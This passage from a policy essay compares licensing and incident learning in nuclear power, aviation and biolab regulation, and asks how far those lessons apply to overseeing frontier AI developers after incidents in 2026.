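The programme also missed similar failures elsewhere. GAO's *High-Containment Laboratories* found that the programme's reporting forms did not require laboratories to identify cases in which germs had survived an attempt to kill them. The programme counted ten such incidents from 2003 to 2015, and GAO found 11 more. At Dugway itself, a former commander had played down earlier incidents that should have prompted changes, according to an Army report described by PBS.

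The Defense Department, which owned the laboratory, stopped all shipments of killed anthrax in July 2015, two months after the discovery in Maryland. Since 2017, federal rules have required laboratories to prove that their killing method works and to certify the material they treat.

### What has made licensed industries safer

Davis-Besse is also good evidence for licensing. After the discovery, the NRC estimated that the reactor could have run for another two to 13 months before the lid failed. At the previous refuelling in 2000, workers had left acid on the lid and restarted the plant. FirstEnergy found the hole through a more thorough inspection, which it carried out because the NRC had demanded it after the discovery at Oconee. The six-week extension did no harm only because the lining held.

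The agency then used a stronger power. Within a week of the discovery, it required FirstEnergy to get its approval before restarting the reactor, as the NRC (2002) recorded in a letter to the plant. The company replaced the lid and the plant's management. It was two years before the NRC let the reactor run again, and it attached a condition that FirstEnergy commission an independent review of the plant's safety culture every year for five years. The shutdown and repairs cost about $640 million. Over roughly 750 days, that comes to

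$640 million ÷ 750 ≈ $850,000 a day

or about seven times the maximum daily fine for a violation at the time. Withholding permission to restart gave FirstEnergy a much stronger reason to fix the plant than a fine would have done.

The longer record is also encouraging. In 1977, a relief valve stuck open at Davis-Besse, and operators noticed in time. The lesson had not reached the operators of Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania when a similar valve stuck open there in March 1979, and part of the core melted. Afterward, the NRC expanded its on-site inspections, and the industry founded an institute to inspect plants and share lessons. A typical American reactor had about seven unplanned automatic shutdowns a year in 1980 and fewer than one by the late 1990s. No commercial reactor in the United States has had a core meltdown since 1979.

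A similar failure led the FAA and NASA to set up a confidential system for reporting near misses in 1976. In December 1974, a TWA plane hit a mountain while approaching Washington's Dulles airport, killing 92 people. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had narrowly avoided the same accident, but United warned only its own pilots. NASA, which has no power to punish anyone, handles the reports, and a pilot who promptly reports an unintentional error can usually avoid a penalty.

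Two crashes in 1996 killed 340 people. In the late 1990s, regulators and airlines began working together to find and remove the most common causes of fatal crashes. The risk of death on American commercial flights fell by 83% between 1998 and 2008. From February 2009 until a collision over Washington in January 2025, no accident on a large American passenger airline killed more than one passenger.

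These figures don show how much of the improvement came from oversight and how much from better equipment and training. But Three Mile Island and the airlines of the 1970s were already licensed, so the improvement came from what regulators and companies added to the licence. The most useful additions were probably reports shared between companies and inspections that followed up on them.

The day before the Lion Air crash, the same plane had the same fault on another flight. A third pilot travelling in the cockpit told the crew which switches to use, and they landed safely. The captain wrote down the warnings he had seen but did not mention the switches. The next crew did not have that information, and everyone on their flight died.

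Regulators can also let follow-up lapse. The NRC set up an office to analyse operating experience after a GAO recommendation in 1978, then closed it in 1999 to save effort. GAO suggests that the closure may have worsened the gaps in the agency's knowledge of acid corrosion before Davis-Besse.

AI companies have had one informal example of this kind of learning, when OpenAI's disclosure of the Hugging Face attack prompted Anthropic to search its own records without a regulator asking it to. An agency with the NRC's powers could have asked every frontier developer to do the same and report back by a deadline.

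### How far the comparison holds for AI

These regulators had engineering standards and long accident records. In 2001, the NRC could rank 69 reactors by their similarity to Oconee, because the industry knew tubes were more likely to crack in reactors that had run longer and hotter. Nobody can yet rank AI models this way, and models of similar scale can behave very differently. Only a handful of companies train frontier models, and each new model may behave differently from the last, so a good record with one is weak evidence about the next.

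Even with decades of data, the NRC had no risk estimate that GAO's consultants trusted. An official deciding whether an AI run could continue would have far less evidence and, as critics of permits point out, no accepted standard for a safe run. Requiring a precise probability of disaster would probably produce an unreliable number.

AI incidents also develop faster. The corrosion at Davis-Besse took years to develop, and the NRC and FirstEnergy negotiated over the inspection for about ten weeks in the autumn of 2001. If officials and OpenAI had negotiated for that long after the alert of 27 June 2026, they would have finished in early September, long after the attack on Hugging Face. The FAA also had some time to study a grounded fleet, whereas a model still in training keeps changing.

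The Dugway case is the closest match to the incidents of 2026. The laboratory believed that its samples were dead, much as Anthropic believed that its test machines were offline, and a direct check would have exposed either mistake. A regulator can arrange such a check without a long accident record or a full understanding of the danger, by asking an outside laboratory to culture a sample or an inspector to try the internet connection.

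Oversight requires people who know what to check. In 2004, the NRC had about 2,900 employees and a budget of $626 million, of which the industry paid 87% through fees. But its regional office had assigned no senior engineer to Davis-Besse from September 1999 to May 2000, which included the refuelling when workers left acid on the reactor lid. The American centre for testing AI models was also short of experienced people, as Dean Ball complained.
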